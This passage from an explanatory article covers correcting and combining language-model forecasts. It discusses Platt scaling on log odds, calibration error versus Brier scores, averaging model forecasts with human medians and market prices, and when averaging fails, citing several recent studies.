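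Users who want separate corrections for different groups or kinds of question need more data. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends at least 50 pairs of real and simulated answers for each condition.

### Correcting probabilities

Subtracting 13 points from a forecast of 5% would give an impossible answer, so researchers usually correct probabilities on the scale of log odds. The most common method, Platt scaling, uses

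log odds of corrected forecast = a × log odds of original forecast + b

The number b moves all forecasts up or down. A value of a above 1 pushes them away from 50%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards it.

Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too cautious. They corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by √3, a value from earlier research, which turns 70% into 81%. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to other questions from the same benchmark lowered the score to 0.1071, but fitting it to a different set of questions lowered it only to 0.1104, about half the improvement.

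The same correction could make other forecasts much worse. Without news, Lu and Zhang's Qwen model made forecasts about twice as spread out as its knowledge justified, so it needed an a below 1. A single system may also need different corrections for different questions. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics, so its developers tested a separate shift for each source.

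About 50 to 100 known answers from the right subject are often enough to calibrate a model's probabilities. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates how likely a model's answers are to be correct. On subjects left out of its training, its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 known answers from the new subject reduced the error to 0.050. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 known answers substantially improved calibration on mathematics questions, but corrections learned on one dataset or model worked unevenly on others.

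Better calibration doesn't necessarily make forecasts more useful. A forecaster who assigns every event the base rate is well calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), two correction methods often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but still left poor Brier scores. Users should check both calibration error and Brier scores.

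### Combining forecasts outside the model

When the supplied information is itself a forecast, the user can leave it out of the prompt and average it with the model's own estimate. The user then chooses how much weight each gets, so the model can't overweight the supplied forecast.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, compared this with showing the forecast to the model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave probabilities for 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then saw the median human forecast and could revise their answers. The prompt asked them to balance the risks of giving the crowd too little weight and relying on it too much.

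| Model | Own forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of own forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The human forecasts improved both models' Brier scores, but the plain average was slightly better. The evidence for the average's advantage is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, because the tests treat three runs of each question as separate cases. The models made larger revisions when they were further from the human median, which is sensible but doesn't show whether they moved too far or not far enough.

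In newer tests, Alur and colleagues asked a model to merge ten forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 of a plain average. A model that could run new searches to settle disagreements, and that replaced the average only when it was highly confident in its revision, scored a better 0.1125. The model was therefore more useful for finding new information than for weighting the forecasts it already had.

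They also combined their system's forecasts with market prices, using whatever weights had worked best on the other questions.

| Questions | Market price | AI system | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the best combination put about two-thirds of the weight on the price and one-third on the system, and it was more accurate than either alone. On the ForecastBench questions, the combination did slightly worse than the system alone. The system's score there matches that of a version whose prompt already included the price, which would explain why adding the price again didn't help.

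Averaging can also fail because one forecaster is much worse or because both make the same mistakes. In the notation of the first section, a plain average of two forecasts has a mean squared error of (A + B + 2C) / 4. This is lower than the better forecaster's error, A, only if

B + 2C < 3A

For example, if A = B = 100 and the errors are unrelated (C = 0), averaging halves the error to 50. If C = 90, the error is still 95.

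*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament to predict how well new ventures would do, in which combining forecasts sometimes made them less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the true one. Combining it with the best human expert's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67, and larger groups of models also did worse than Gemini alone. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, raised the correlation to 0.77, but that gain could be due to chance.

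*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes research in which the forecasts of leading models were often highly correlated. This limits the benefit of averaging them, so choosing the most accurate models is not enough. Differences between models also seem to matter when they exchange arguments. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of three models were given one another's forecasts and reasoning before revising their own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such exchanges improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

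Putting a figure in the prompt can work better than combining it with the model's prediction afterward. In the polling study by Bang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted groups' answers more accurately when it saw the poll's overall result than when the researchers added its predicted gap to that result. A strong model may be able to give a figure more or less weight as each case requires, which a fixed average can't do. Both methods are easy to test on the same set of cases with known answers.

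### Before dropping an input

An input that fails the test may still contain valuable information, so it makes sense to correct it before discarding it. In the turnout example, the raw poll reduced the typical error from 10 points to 9.5 at best, but to about 4.5 after its offset was removed. A user who tested only the raw poll would probably have discarded it. For Argentina, the user could replace "62.2% are willing to pay" with "a formula fitted to other countries predicts an average guess of about 38%". Whether models would weight that number well is untested.

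Average errors can also hide the value of an input that matters only occasionally. A weather warning adds nothing to most forecasts of electricity demand but may be essential during a heat wave. The user should test whether including warnings improves forecasts on the days that have them, even if that leaves few cases.

The main difficulty is getting test cases with known answers. A new model may have the old test cases in its training data, so the user needs new ones, and for forecasts that means waiting for events to happen. Conditions can change in the meantime, so an offset measured before a change in survey wording, or before a public campaign about climate opinion, may be wrong afterwards.

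Rare events such as national elections will never provide hundreds of comparable cases, so weights and corrections fitted to the handful of past elections would mostly reflect chance. A plain average of the model's own estimate and a poll-based forecast is usually safer, provided the forecast already allows for the polls' known errors.
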